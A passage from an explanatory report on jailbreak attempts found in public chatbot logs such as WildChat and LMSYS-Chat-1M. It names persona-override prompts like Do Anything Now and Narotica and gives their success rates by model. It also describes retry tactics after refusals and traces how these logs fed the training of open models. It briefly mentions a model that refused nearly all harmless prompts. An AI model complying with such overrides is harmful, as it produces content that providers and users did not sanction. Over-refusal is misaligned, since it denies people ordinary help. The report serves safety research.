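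The definition also leaves out the attempts that matter most to the argument. A skilled attacker can phrase a harmful request in polite, harmless-looking language. If the user's messages stay below the cut-off, the conversation counts as normal, even when the chatbot's reply is toxic. So does an attempt that obtains working instructions for fraud in a calm tone. The best-disguised attacks would therefore tend to fall into the comparison group.

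The twelve measures also probably don't capture ingenuity. A long prompt copied from Reddit would score higher on length than a short, original trick, even though pasting it took no skill. Shen and colleagues found that prompts users had tagged as jailbreaks were on average 1.5 times as long as the other prompts in their collection, and that the jailbreak prompts often got longer when OpenAI updated ChatGPT. Length alone is weak evidence of sophistication, but the findings suggest that a better definition of jailbreaking would reveal larger differences.

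Creo and colleagues found that none of their measures followed a power law, a pattern in which extreme cases are rare but enormously larger than typical ones. They take this as another sign of a natural ceiling. But the two alternatives they tested, the exponential and lognormal distributions, have no upper limit either. Ruling out a power law shows that extreme values are less common than they would be under one, but it doesn't show that a maximum exists.

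The team also compared specialised communities with the general public and found mostly small differences. They counted ShareGPT as a specialised community because the site encouraged people to share their "wildest" conversations. But most of the conversations they read in samples from ShareGPT and the two DEF CON datasets were not jailbreak attempts, so the comparison provides little evidence about expert attackers.

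Creo and colleagues acknowledge that more sophisticated jailbreaks could exist, and that their data reflect only what users tried during the period studied. The data do support the narrower conclusion that people whose chats contained toxic language wrote in much the same style as everyone else, and that WildChat users' messages as a whole did not become noticeably more elaborate over about a year.

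### Who the free services attracted

WildChat's anonymity and the links to it on Reddit probably drew some people who wanted to try jailbreaks. People who repeatedly break ChatGPT's rules risk losing their accounts, but WildChat didn't require an account. Reddit was also one of the main places where jailbreak prompts circulated, so someone who wanted to try a new one could easily have found a link to the free chatbot there.

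Free access also brought in people with no special interest in jailbreaks. Russia, mainland China and Hong Kong account for about 30% of WildChat's IP addresses, and OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in any of them. For many users there, the service may have been the easiest way to use ChatGPT. Others may have come because GPT-4 normally required a paid subscription. These users' ordinary conversations lower the share of jailbreak attempts, so selection pushes the rate in both directions, and the net effect is unclear.

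Company studies give some idea of more typical use. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) classified a representative sample of conversations on OpenAI's consumer service. Practical guidance, information seeking and writing made up nearly 80% of them, and self-expression was a small category. According to The Nightly's *ChatGPT's most searched*, games and role play, which fall within self-expression, made up 0.4% of conversations, including those in which people treated the chatbot as an "AI girlfriend".

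That 0.4% is not comparable with WildChat's sexual content, because a request for an erotic story would probably count as writing in OpenAI's scheme. The scheme also has no category for jailbreak attempts. OpenAI's *Signals individual data*, updated in October 2026, continues the series to September 2026, again by topic and purpose and only for personal accounts.

*How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (Ma, Gero and colleagues, 2026) compared 37,845 Australian conversations from the extended WildChat with OpenAI's worldwide figures. Self-expression made up 16.7% of the Australian conversations and 7.5% of OpenAI's. Among conversations unrelated to work, the shares were 40.7% and 11.0%. The team used the version of WildChat that excludes flagged conversations, so openly sexual chats can't explain much of the difference.

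This is weak evidence that WildChat attracted people who wanted companionship or role play, because self-expression was generally below 10% of the Australian conversations until December 2024 and then climbed to 60% in June 2025. A jump that large in one country's data could come from a few very active sources, such as the automated agent that Potts and Sudhof found in the same log. The seven jailbreak prompts date from April 2024 or earlier, when the Australian figure was much closer to OpenAI's.

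The same study found that 61.1% of the Australian conversations left in WildChat after filtering were related to work, compared with 37.3% in OpenAI's data. Ma and colleagues caution that the two sources differ in users, dates and methods, and treat the comparison as descriptive.

Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, has also compared its users with those in the public logs. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that uses AI to summarise conversations and group them by task, so that staff don't have to read them. In a million conversations from Claude's free and Pro plans, the most common uses were coding, writing and research. The team ran the tool on LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat as well. Coding made up 15% to 25% of conversations in all three datasets, but LMSYS-Chat-1M had more conversations that openly tested the models' abilities and limits.

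That difference makes sense for a site built around comparing models, since one way to tell two models apart is to ask for something near the limits of what they will do. The same visitor might never make such a request while using a chatbot for work.

Tamkin and colleagues do not report a rate of jailbreak attempts on Claude for comparison. To protect privacy, their tool discards any group of conversations that comes from too few accounts. The results could therefore omit a jailbreak prompt that a handful of people used hundreds of times, and that kind of repetition produced many of the known attempts in WildChat.

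### What people say about their motives

In *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) give the fullest account of why people attack chatbots. They interviewed 28 people in December 2022 and January 2023, soon after ChatGPT's launch. They started with the most active participants in online discussions of jailbreaking and asked each one to suggest others. The interviewees included security researchers, software engineers, students, an artist and someone who worked at a cannabis farm.

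Most said they did it for fun. Many were curious about the technology, and some described spending an hour or two on trial and error. Some treated it as a game with a known goal, such as getting a recipe for an illegal drug they didn't intend to make, and one challenged friends and family to play. Others worried about the risks of AI and wanted to show that the companies' safeguards were weak. A few did it for their jobs or hoped to be hired, and many mentioned the attention a good example got on social media.

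All the interviewees said they meant no harm. Inie and colleagues deliberately studied people who shared their methods openly, and they concede that interviewees would be unlikely to admit to illegal activity. The sample was also heavily male. The team approached twelve people who were not men, and only four agreed to take part.

The interviews took place months before WildChat began, and the interviewees were the kind of people who invent and publicise jailbreaks. The hundreds of WildChat users who pasted in an erotic persona are more like the people who use those jailbreaks. Curiosity and concern about safety may explain why people wrote many of the early prompts, but not why someone used one of them 18 times.

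Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, surveyed 906 adults in the United Kingdom in mid-2024 who used a chatbot at least once a week. About a quarter (231) said they had tried to get a chatbot to produce something it had at first refused. Their reasons were exploring the chatbot's limits (129 people), entertainment (121) and wanting specific information (120), and some people gave more than one.

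Two people added reasons of their own. One was writing a book and wanted help with a gory scene, and the other felt the chatbot had misunderstood a harmless request. Women made up 26% of those who had tried jailbreaking, compared with 42% of all respondents. Age made no clear difference.

A quarter of regular users is far more than the 0.6% of WildChat addresses that used a well-known prompt, but the two figures measure different things. The survey counts anyone who had ever tried, and rewording a refused question once would be enough. The WildChat search finds only people who used one of seven texts on that service. If the survey is roughly right, most people who push back against a refusal do it in their own words, and a search for famous prompts misses nearly all of them.

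The survey doesn't show how many people wanted sexual content. That was not one of its three main answers, and people looking for erotica could have chosen "entertainment" or given no reason. Self-reports about this are also likely to be incomplete, even in an anonymous survey.

Users of social chatbots have a somewhat different mix of aims. Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2025) built the 609 test prompts in *RICoTA* from conversations that users had with a Korean social chatbot and then posted on a Reddit-like forum. Some users were testing the chatbot or playing games with it, while others tried to start sexual exchanges or to "tame" it. As with ShareGPT, these are the conversations that people thought worth sharing.

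### Is there hostility toward the AI itself?

Some people set out to mistreat chatbots. *Taming Toxic Talk* (2026) describes an experiment in which chatbots talked with people who had posted toxic comments online. Researchers read 150 of the 553 conversations closely and found that some users tried to manipulate or demean the chatbot. *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (2026) reports that one motive for using the role-play service Character.AI is to feel power and control by dominating a chatbot. Neither study gives a rate that could apply to the public logs.

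Moderation flags are a poor way to find such hostility because they don't identify its target. The Moderation API classed 0.70% of turns in WildChat as harassment and 0.14% as hate, but an insult aimed at the chatbot, a cruel line spoken by a character in a story and an abusive email that someone wants translated could all receive the same label.

Jailbreak prompts can look like bullying even when the user did not intend it. Many are full of commands, and some versions of Do Anything Now threaten the character with a loss of points each time it refuses. A user who copied the text did not choose its tone, and its author may have included the threat only because it seemed to work.

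The interviews suggest that people saw the model more as an obstacle. The most common metaphor Inie and colleagues found was a fortress, with walls to get around and guards to slip past. A few people described the model as a captive or servant. One of them talked about subjugating the models and later asked the researchers to keep the remark anonymous.

To measure hostility in the logs, people would have to read the conversations, decide whom each insult was aimed at, and separate the user's own words from pasted text. Angry messages after a refusal would probably be the best place to start, since users are more likely to have written those themselves.

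## How often did the attempts succeed?

About half of the uses of well-known jailbreak prompts in WildChat drew a reply that an automatic classifier flagged as harmful. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, the equivalent rate ranges from 6% to 95% depending on the model, although many of the prompts counted as attempts there were plain requests. These rates describe chatbots from 2023 and early 2024. Newer models generally resist such prompts better, but nobody seems to have published how often the logged attempts succeed against them.

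When a jailbreak attempt succeeds, the log contains a compliant reply instead of a refusal. Instruction tuning on the original replies makes a model more likely to respond the same way to similar prompts, so two logs with the same number of attempts could have opposite effects on how often the model complies with jailbreaks.

### The named prompts in WildChat

Zhao and colleagues counted a jailbreak prompt as successful if either Detoxify or the Moderation API flagged the chatbot's response to it. The last column below is their success rate for each prompt multiplied by the number of times the prompt occurs.

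| Prompt | Success rate | Flagged replies (approx.) |
|---|---|---|
| JailMommy | 71.16% | 195 |
| NsfwGPT | 68.34% | 1,151 |
| EroticaChan | 65.91% | 582 |
| Narotica | 61.82% | 2,413 |
| 4chan user | 60.78% | 248 |
| Alphabreak | 38.42% | 137 |
| Do Anything Now | 15.83% | 370 |
| All seven | 52% | 5,096 |

The three prompts with openly erotic names produced about four fifths of the flagged replies, so the compliant replies these prompts left in WildChat are mostly sexual stories.

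Do Anything Now has by far the lowest rate, at 15.83%. It was a very well-known jailbreak, so OpenAI had good reason to train its models against it. The two classifiers used to judge success may also explain part of the gap. This prompt isn't limited to sexual text, and a calm, accurate answer about how to commit fraud would probably not trigger either classifier. Some users may also have followed the prompt with a harmless request, so ChatGPT didn't necessarily refuse the other 84%.

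### The fall in June 2023

In April and May 2023, the classifiers flagged a larger share of the chatbot's replies than of users' messages in WildChat. After June, the share of replies flagged dropped sharply below the share of users' messages flagged and continued to decline. Zhao and colleagues attribute the change mainly to OpenAI's model update of 27 June. The timing fits, and Creo and colleagues found little change in the toxicity of users' messages from month to month.

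However, two other studies suggest that the update did little to stop jailbreaks on GPT-3.5, the model behind most of WildChat. *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (2023) tested the March and June versions of OpenAI's models by combining one persona override with a set of sensitive questions. GPT-3.5 answered 100% of them in March and 96% in June, while GPT-4 dropped from 78% to 31%.

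The improvement in GPT-4 can't explain the fall, because WildChat contains no conversations with GPT-4's June version. Its GPT-4 conversations come from the March 2023 version and two later ones.

Shen and colleagues found much the same for GPT-3.5. Prompts from the main jailbreak communities worked about equally well on the March and June versions, then stopped working on the November version. That version refused even a simple sum when the team combined it with the prompts, so OpenAI may have added a safeguard that recognised the prompts themselves. WildChat doesn't include the November version of GPT-3.5 either.

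The suspension of the GPT-4 chatbot from July to October may have contributed to the fall. Without a jailbreak, the March version of GPT-4 answered 21% of the sensitive questions, compared with 2% for GPT-3.5, so the suspension removed the more permissive model. The June version of GPT-3.5 may also have refused more plain requests for erotica, though neither study tested this. Monthly success rates for the seven named prompts would help explain the fall, but Zhao and colleagues report only the overall rates.

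### Success by model in LMSYS-Chat-1M

Zheng and colleagues call a conversation a "success" if the Moderation API flagged any of the model's replies. The table shows the number of successes divided by the number of "attempts", which are conversations with a flagged user message. The last column comes from a separate test in which they gave the same 50 prompts to six models.

| Model | "Successes" | Per "attempt" | 50-prompt test |
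|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 53 | 6% | 16% |
| Claude-2 | 18 | 23% | 18% |
| GPT-4 | 109 | 30% | 34% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 94 | 54% | 34% |
| Alpaca-13B | 2,112 | 69% | 74% |
| Vicuna-13B | 13,463 | 85% | 66% |
| Vicuna-33B | 6,721 | 95% | Not tested |

The two Vicuna models, which had no safety-related training, account for 89% of the successes in the table. GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and Claude-2 together account for only 221, so the number of successful jailbreaks in the training data depends heavily on which models' replies are kept.

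The rates per attempt are only approximate, because a flagged reply doesn't have to follow a flagged message. In Zhao and colleagues' sample from this log, the API flagged 4.12% of replies but only 3.08% of user turns, so at least a quarter of the flagged replies must have followed unflagged messages. Some conversations may count as successes without counting as attempts, which would make the rates too high.

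Some of the counts are also small. Only 18 of the 78 attempts on Claude-2 succeeded, which is consistent with an underlying success rate anywhere from about 15% to 34%. The table therefore doesn't show that Claude-2 was harder to jailbreak than GPT-4.

For the 50-prompt test, Zheng and colleagues took the top five attempts from each of ten models, without explaining how they ranked the attempts. They ran the new replies through the Moderation API. With 50 prompts, one reply changes a model's rate by two percentage points, so Llama-2-13B-chat and Claude-2 differ by a single reply.

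The two sets of figures differ mainly because each model's log rate depends on what its own visitors typed. Many of the messages to Llama-2-13B-chat were probably plain requests that it easily refused, and the selected prompts were harder. The log rates also count a flagged reply at any point in a conversation. A long erotic role play gives the API many replies to flag, which may be why GPT-3.5 Turbo and Vicuna-13B have higher rates in the log than in the test. The test also used a later version of Vicuna-13B.

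The 50-prompt test is small, but it compares models more fairly than the log rates do. The log rates are more useful for estimating what a training file contains.

### Trying again after a refusal

Chatbots choose their words with some randomness, so the same prompt can get a refusal one time and an answer the next. *RAW* (Kireyev, 2026) used this randomness to study how people react to refusals in LMSYS-Chat-1M and the extended WildChat. A language model labelled whether the first reply in each conversation was a refusal, and the main analysis covered English conversations whose opening message had at least a slight moderation score.

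Llama-2-13B-chat refused 68% of these risky openings. Vicuna-13B refused 537 of 2,207, or 24%, which is high for a model without safety training. Kireyev also found identical messages that Vicuna-13B refused in one conversation and answered in another. These refusals can include cases where a model declined because it lacked an ability, so the figures don't measure safety alone.

In a sample of GPT-3.5 Turbo conversations that Kireyev selected for risky content, 78% of the non-empty messages after a refusal repeated or escalated the request. Jailbreak-style tactics appeared in 17.3% of them, compared with 4.6% of messages after the chatbot had complied. Of all third messages after a refusal, 41% were blank. A blank message made the chatbot generate another reply, which often contained the content it had just refused to write.

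Users in that sample were unusually persistent, and blank messages made up at most 5.5% of the follow-ups in the other main samples. Still, the sample shows that one conversation can contain both a refusal and a compliant reply. When this happens, the success rate is higher per conversation than per prompt.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that if each try has an independent 1% chance of success, 90 tries give about a 60% chance that at least one works. They also asked Llama 2-7B to answer 50 harmful requests 100 times each, without a jailbreak. None of the requests succeeded with one reply each, but with 100 replies each, half drew at least one that a model judge counted as harmful.

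### Can the judges be trusted?

In this research, a judge is whatever decides if a reply counts as a success. The classifiers used for WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M check for harmful language but not whether the reply answers the request. They can flag a reply that involved no jailbreak and miss a harmful one, as they can with users' messages.

The choice between the two classifiers makes a big difference to the results. In WildChat, Detoxify flagged 3.91% of the chatbot's replies, about half its rate for user turns, while the Moderation API flagged 5.18%, not far below its rate for user turns. Yan and colleagues found a similar pattern in ShareChat. Detoxify flagged more user messages than the Moderation API on four of the five platforms, and the Moderation API flagged more replies than Detoxify on four of the five.

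Some other studies use keyword matching, which counts a reply as a success if it contains no standard refusal phrase. Others use a language model to judge success from the request and the reply together. In October 2026, Nguyen and colleagues compared these two methods and a trained classifier. They tested eight families of attack on three small open models, using 50 harmful requests.

One family of attempts, based on translation, succeeded in 144 of 150 cases (96.0%) according to keyword matching, 94 (62.7%) according to the trained classifier and 4 (2.7%) according to the model judge. The team read 50 of the replies from Vicuna-7B and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, without refusing it or helping with it.

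The model judge was not always the strictest. For another family, it counted 37.3% of cases as successes, while the trained classifier counted none. Nguyen and colleagues had no independent human labels for these replies, so they couldn't determine which judge was right. In the test with 100 replies per request, keyword matching gave a success rate of 100%, the model judge gave 50%, and one author's informal reading gave about 42%.

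Comparisons with human labels also find large errors. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) tested judges on 596 replies that people had labelled. A classifier trained for the task caught 97.4% of the harmful replies, but about one in six of the replies it flagged was harmless. Three general language models caught between 6% and 65% of the harmful replies. Adding one refusal sentence to the start of a harmful reply reversed the language models' verdicts in 39% to 88% of cases. That could matter for chat logs, where a reply may open with an apology or a warning and then do what the user asked.

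The effect of such errors depends on the true success rate. In *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), an automated judge counted 2.3% of failed attempts as successes and missed 23.6% of real successes. If the true success rate were 30%, a judge with those error rates would report about 25%, which would make a weakly defended model look somewhat safer than it is. If the true rate were 1%, it would report about 3%, so attacks on a well-defended model would appear to succeed three times as often as they do.

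Errors also accumulate when a judge has many chances to find a success, as when one flagged reply makes a whole conversation count. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examined attacks that generate many replies and need only one to be judged successful. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest rate after correction for false positives.

### How do newer models respond?

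OpenAI has used WildChat to test its models since at least 2024. For the *o1 System Card*, OpenAI (2024) selected the 200 conversations whose last user message scored highest in each category of the Moderation API. GPT-4o avoided unsafe output in 94.5% of cases and o1 in 98%, according to an automatic grader that applied OpenAI's own content policy. These were the most toxic conversations in the log, which are not the same set as the jailbreak attempts.

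*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) describes a larger and more recent test. Five OpenAI models, from o3 to GPT-5.4 Thinking, wrote new final replies to about 100,000 random WildChat conversations, and another model graded the replies for 19 kinds of problem, including sexual content, violence and help with crime. The researchers wanted to see whether an old public log could predict failures in current use. The predictions were usually within about a factor of ten of the real rates.

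Sheahan and Carroll don't report a separate rate for jailbreak attempts. A random sample of that size could include up to about 950 conversations with one of the seven well-known prompts, so OpenAI probably has enough data to calculate the rate. These conversations would be a demanding test in one respect, because the new model sees the earlier turns, in which the 2023 chatbot may already have complied.

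*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) found that estimates from WildChat were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for estimates from recent private conversations. A low failure rate on prompts from 2023 is therefore only a rough guide to how a model handles current attempts.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, describes the model as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol. The company also checks that jailbreaks found in earlier testing no longer work. The overview gives no success rates.

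For Anthropic's models, the closest evidence comes from tests of fixed templates, which are more like the copied prompts in the logs than attacks that adapt to each refusal are. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found templates to be the least successful of four kinds of attack. The most successful kind worked in 5% to 9% of attempts, where a success required four of five judges to agree. On the two kinds of attack that all three models faced, the success rate was higher for the later Fable 5.1 (8.19%) than for Fable 5 (2.72%).

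Old prompts still work on some small open models. *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) collected 73 prompts from Reddit, Discord, research papers and other sources. Among runs that didn't time out, the prompts succeeded in 49 of 53 on the smallest Gemma 3 model tested, 36 of 52 on a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model and 1 of 55 on a small DeepSeek-R1 model.

*Olmo 3* (2025), the paper on Ai2's open model, reports an equally wide range on a set of artificial jailbreak prompts that the WildTeaming researchers built from tactics they had found in the logs. The models it compares refused between 12.6% and 99.6% of the harmful prompts. The model that refused 99.6% scored only 5.7% on similar but harmless prompts, so it was apparently refusing almost everything.

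Success rates are still generally falling. *JailMeter* (2026) tested 11 published jailbreak methods on 12 Llama and GPT models and found lower success rates on the newer models. Smaller models sometimes resisted better than larger ones because they couldn't follow the more complicated prompts, so their resistance isn't a sign of better safety training. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* that stronger safeguards push attackers towards more complex jailbreaks. The prompts that WildChat users pasted in 2023 may therefore be a poor sample of the attacks that work today.

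## How did the logs enter the training of open models?

Developers have reused the logs in three forms. Early projects trained on whole conversations, including the original replies. In 2024, Tülu 3 used conversations that its developers had filtered. Since 2025, several projects have kept only the users' messages and had a newer model write the replies. Most of the filters served purposes unrelated to jailbreaks, such as stopping a new model from calling itself ChatGPT, so they kept or removed jailbreak attempts largely by accident.

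A regenerated reply changes what a jailbreak attempt teaches, because the effect then depends on whether the newer model refuses.

### Vicuna and ShareGPT

The Vicuna Team released its chatbot in March 2023. The team started with LLaMA, a language model from Meta, and trained the 13-billion-parameter version on about 70,000 ShareGPT conversations for around $300.

They describe the cleaning in one sentence, without giving their criteria for "inappropriate or low-quality samples" or the number removed. Because they kept the dataset private, outsiders can't count the jailbreak attempts in it. The filter may have removed sexual stories, but a jailbreak attempt that ChatGPT politely refused could easily have looked appropriate.

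Vicuna's training method also affected what it could learn from the jailbreak attempts that remained in the logs. Training reduces the loss, a number that measures how badly a model predicts a text. The Vicuna Team counted the loss only on the chatbot's side of each conversation, so Vicuna learned how to answer jailbreak prompts but got no direct practice in writing them.

The team also cut long conversations into segments of at most 2,048 tokens, or very roughly 1,500 English words. A persona override in the first message could end up in one segment and the explicit replies it produced in the next. The model would then train on compliant replies with no jailbreak prompt before them, which could teach it to write such text without one. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happened.

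Other developers couldn't get Vicuna's dataset, so they mostly used a copy that volunteers had rebuilt, as Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) note in *Tülu 3*. Although the copy's name includes "unfiltered", winglian recommended it in the Hugging Face discussion *sharegpt dataset* because it had fewer "as an AI model" replies. Winglian also pointed to a "free" Vicuna trained on an earlier version of the copy. Removing such replies removes many refusals, so the jailbreak attempts that remain are more likely to have worked.

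### Training on the logs as they were

Zhao and colleagues trained WildLlama to show that WildChat could produce a good chatbot without any curation. They trained Llama-2 7B, a later model from Meta, on the raw log up to 16 July 2023, making three passes through the data. They used the same code and settings as Vicuna, which included splitting conversations longer than 2,048 tokens.

Because the log was raw, WildLlama's training data would have included the jailbreak attempts made by that date, along with ChatGPT's replies. Most of the period it covers came before the end of June 2023, when ChatGPT became less likely to produce flagged text.

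Zheng and colleagues ran a similar test with two small subsets of LMSYS-Chat-1M. They trained one Llama-2 7B model, HighQuality-7B, on 45,000 conversations with models from OpenAI and Anthropic. They trained another, Upvote-7B, on 39,000 conversations, chosen by visitors' votes, with open models.

The table gives each model's score on MT-bench, a test in which GPT-4 grades answers to questions on subjects such as writing, coding and mathematics. Where there are two numbers, the first comes from Zhao and colleagues and the second from Zheng and colleagues. All the models have about 7 billion parameters.

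| Model | Training after the base model | MT-bench |
|---|---|---|
| WildLlama | Raw WildChat to 16 July 2023 | 6.35 |
| Llama-2 Chat | Meta's own chat training | 6.26, 6.27 |
| Vicuna | ShareGPT | 6.13, 6.17 |
| HighQuality-7B | LMSYS-Chat-1M, replies from OpenAI and Anthropic models | 6.03 |
| Upvote-7B | LMSYS-Chat-1M, replies from open models | 5.86 |
| Llama-2 7B | None | 3.95 |

These scores explain why developers wanted the logs. All four models trained on the logs scored far higher than the base model, and WildLlama slightly beat Meta's chat version. HighQuality-7B nearly matched Vicuna with less than a tenth as much training text. Zheng and colleagues caution that LMSYS-Chat-1M may contain questions from MT-bench, which could have raised the scores of their two models.

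MT-bench doesn't test whether a model refuses jailbreak attempts, so a model could learn to comply with every persona override in the log without lowering its score. WildLlama did particularly well on role play, which may be partly due to the stories in WildChat, but most of the log's creative writing is unrelated to jailbreaks.

Zheng and colleagues don't describe removing flagged conversations from either of their two sets. Choosing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic models probably reduced the number of compliant replies anyway. In their published counts, about 1.3% of conversations with GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and Claude-2 contain a flagged reply, compared with 3.9% for the two larger Vicuna models.

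Choosing by votes could have had the opposite effect. A visitor who asked two models for an explicit story and got it from only one would probably vote for that model. If so, Upvote-7B's training data favoured compliant replies, though the paper includes no test of this.

### The Vicuna loop

Vicuna was trained on ShareGPT, a public log of conversations with ChatGPT, and its own replies then became part of another public log, LMSYS-Chat-1M. Its 13B and 33B versions answered 521,823 of the million conversations in that dataset, or just over half. Later models could therefore be trained on the replies of a model that had itself been trained to imitate ChatGPT.

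Training a model on another model's replies can pass on refusals. Vicuna-13B had no safety training, so it most likely learned the refusals that Kireyev found from ChatGPT's refusals in ShareGPT. A developer who trains a model on Vicuna's replies would then copy those refusals indirectly.

Compliant replies are a bigger concern. The two Vicuna models produced flagged replies in 20,184 conversations. A model trained on LMSYS-Chat-1M as it stands would mostly learn Vicuna's way of handling harmful requests, including those that involve no jailbreak.

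Upvote-7B comes closest to a direct test of the loop, since it was trained on open models' answers and Vicuna was by far the most used of those models. It scored lowest among the log-trained models, and Zheng and colleagues concluded that the open models' answers weren't yet good enough. They suggested having other models write new answers, which would break the loop by replacing Vicuna's replies but would leave the jailbreak prompts in place.

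### Filtered conversations in Tülu 3

Lambert and colleagues used WildChat on a larger scale to train Tülu 3, a family of open models from Ai2 built on Meta's Llama 3.1. They published the models, training data and code. WildChat supplied 100,000 of the 939,344 prompts in the instruction-tuning mix. The team found that real conversations like these improved general chat ability.

They generally kept an original reply if a person or a leading model had written it. They took only conversations with GPT-4 from WildChat. They started with the full version of the log, so the pool they chose from included the flagged conversations.

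GPT-4 was not always the safer choice. About 29% of the GPT-4 conversations in WildChat are with the March 2023 version, according to Zhao and colleagues' figures. In the test described earlier, that version answered 78% of sensitive questions when a persona override came first. The other 71% of the GPT-4 conversations are with two later versions, for which the log has no separate jailbreak figures.

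If the seven well-known jailbreak prompts were as common in the GPT-4 part as in the whole log, a random sample of 100,000 conversations would include up to about 950 of them. The filters may have changed that number, though neither of the two main filters was designed to change it.

#### A filter for mentions of OpenAI

Lambert and colleagues removed empty replies and replies with information about models or their developers. Removing the latter makes sense because a new model shouldn't claim that OpenAI made it. But ChatGPT often mentioned being an AI model when it refused. Depending on how broad it was, the filter could have removed refusals and left compliant replies, much as happened in the altered ShareGPT copy.

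Elsewhere, the paper describes filtering all the datasets for keywords such as "OpenAI", without limiting this to replies. A filter that also covered users' messages would have removed some jailbreak attempts. For example, the persona override that Zhao and colleagues print mentions OpenAI's content policies several times. Filtering for the same keyword could therefore make the data safer or less safe, depending on whether the filter checked users' messages or replies.

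#### A filter for test questions

The other main filter removed prompts that overlapped with the tests the team planned to use, because a model that has already seen a test question can get a misleadingly high score. The team looked for shared runs of eight tokens, which are words or parts of words, and treated a test question as overlapping if more than half of it appeared in such runs. They compared only users' messages, since the replies in training sets often come from other models.

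For WildChat, this step removed 5.4% of the GPT-4 conversations, or roughly 13,000, because they overlapped with safety tests. Known jailbreak prompts make up a far smaller share of WildChat, so many of the removed conversations were probably something else, such as plain harmful requests. But a safety test built from jailbreak prompts that circulated online would share long passages with the copies in WildChat. This step may therefore have filtered out jailbreaks more effectively than any other, even though its purpose was to keep the tests fair.

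It would have missed prompts that users wrote themselves and any well-known ones that weren't in the tests. Developers who used different tests would also have removed different conversations.

#### Preference training and ShareGPT

Lambert and colleagues used WildChat again at a later stage of Tülu 3's training, when they trained the model on comparisons between better and worse replies. They took 100,000 WildChat prompts, generated new replies with Tülu 3 and other models, and had a judge compare the replies in pairs. The original ChatGPT replies no longer mattered, and the effect of a jailbreak attempt depended on whether the judge preferred a refusal or a compliant reply.

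The team left out ShareGPT for legal reasons, writing that its users had not agreed to have their chats used for training or even released as a dataset. They also removed part of UltraFeedback and rejected HelpSteer2 because both datasets contained ShareGPT prompts. These exclusions would have removed any jailbreak attempts in that material, though that was not their purpose.

### New replies to old prompts

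#### Olmo 3

Ai2's next project relied more on regenerated replies. *Olmo 3* covers two main kinds of chat model. The Think models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the Instruct models answer directly.

The instruction-tuning mix for Olmo's 7B Think model includes 83,054 WildChat prompts, only some of which were used in Tülu 3. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, generated new reasoning and answers for them. If a prompt was a jailbreak attempt, Olmo would therefore learn from the reasoning that led R1 to comply or refuse, as well as from its final answer.

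The developers then removed examples with unclear licences, unfinished reasoning, a lot of repetition, or mentions of other AI developers. They also removed examples with many Chinese characters or with reasoning that reflected Chinese political values. They sorted conversations by topic and cut back on simple greetings and requests for images. This list doesn't include a check for jailbreak attempts or harmful answers.

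Before training the 32B Think model, the developers removed irrelevant prompts and more replies in which the responding model gave itself another identity. This left 76,209 WildChat prompts, about 8% fewer than before. In principle, the identity filter could also catch answers in which R1 took on a jailbreak persona, but it would miss them if it looked only for the names of real models.

The Instruct mix uses far more of the log, with 302,406 WildChat prompts. Lambert and colleagues had 241,307 GPT-4 conversations available, so unless some prompts are repeated, the mix must also draw on other conversations. The number of prompts doesn't show who wrote the replies, so it can't show whether any jailbreak attempts came with ChatGPT's original answers.

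*Olmo 3* also describes preference training with 40,701 WildChat prompts. In its method, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model writes the preferred reply and a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model writes the rejected one. The method relies on the larger model's answer being better. That is reasonable for mathematics, but if the larger model complied with a jailbreak attempt and the smaller one refused, the pair would teach Olmo to prefer complying, or to prefer refusing if the replies were reversed.

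#### Nemotron Nano 2

NVIDIA used even more logged prompts to train its small reasoning model, according to *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025). The conversational part of the training data includes prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M and about 550,000 from WildChat. Qwen3-235B, a large open model from Alibaba, generated new replies to these prompts.

None of Vicuna's or ChatGPT's answers to those prompts remain. The new model's response to persona overrides therefore depends partly on how Qwen3-235B responded to those prompts. The paper gives no refusal rate for them.

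NVIDIA checked for harmful answers in a separate safety set of about 2,000 examples. DeepSeek R1 wrote the replies in this set, and guard models, which are classifiers trained to recognise unsafe text, confirmed that the replies were safe. The paper describes this check only for the safety set. If the 550,000 WildChat prompts resembled the full log, they could include up to about 5,200 conversations with one of the seven known jailbreak prompts, more than twice the number of safety examples. The number would be lower if NVIDIA started with the ordinary version of WildChat.

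NVIDIA also produced about 5 million multilingual examples by translating its existing English training data, so a compliant reply to a jailbreak attempt could appear again in several languages.

A later stage used 16,000 LMSYS prompts for reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. NVIDIA added precise instructions to each prompt, and a program gave points for following them. Such a program might count paragraphs, for example, but it wouldn't detect a harmful request. If the prompts included a jailbreak attempt, a harmful answer in the right format would score higher than a plain refusal in the wrong one.

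#### WildChat-50M

In *WILDCHAT-50M*, Feuer and Hegde (2025) released a public dataset of regenerated replies. They gave the WildChat prompts to more than 50 open models, the largest with 104 billion parameters, and collected over a million conversations from each. The work took about two months on a shared computing cluster. They chose WildChat over LMSYS-Chat-1M partly because it covers a wider range of uses, including potentially toxic ones.

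They kept the users' messages unchanged, so the jailbreak attempts are still there, each with dozens of different answers. In longer conversations, the user's second message was a response to ChatGPT, so it may not fit what the new model said. After a new refusal, the next logged message might be a request for another chapter of a story that the new model never began.

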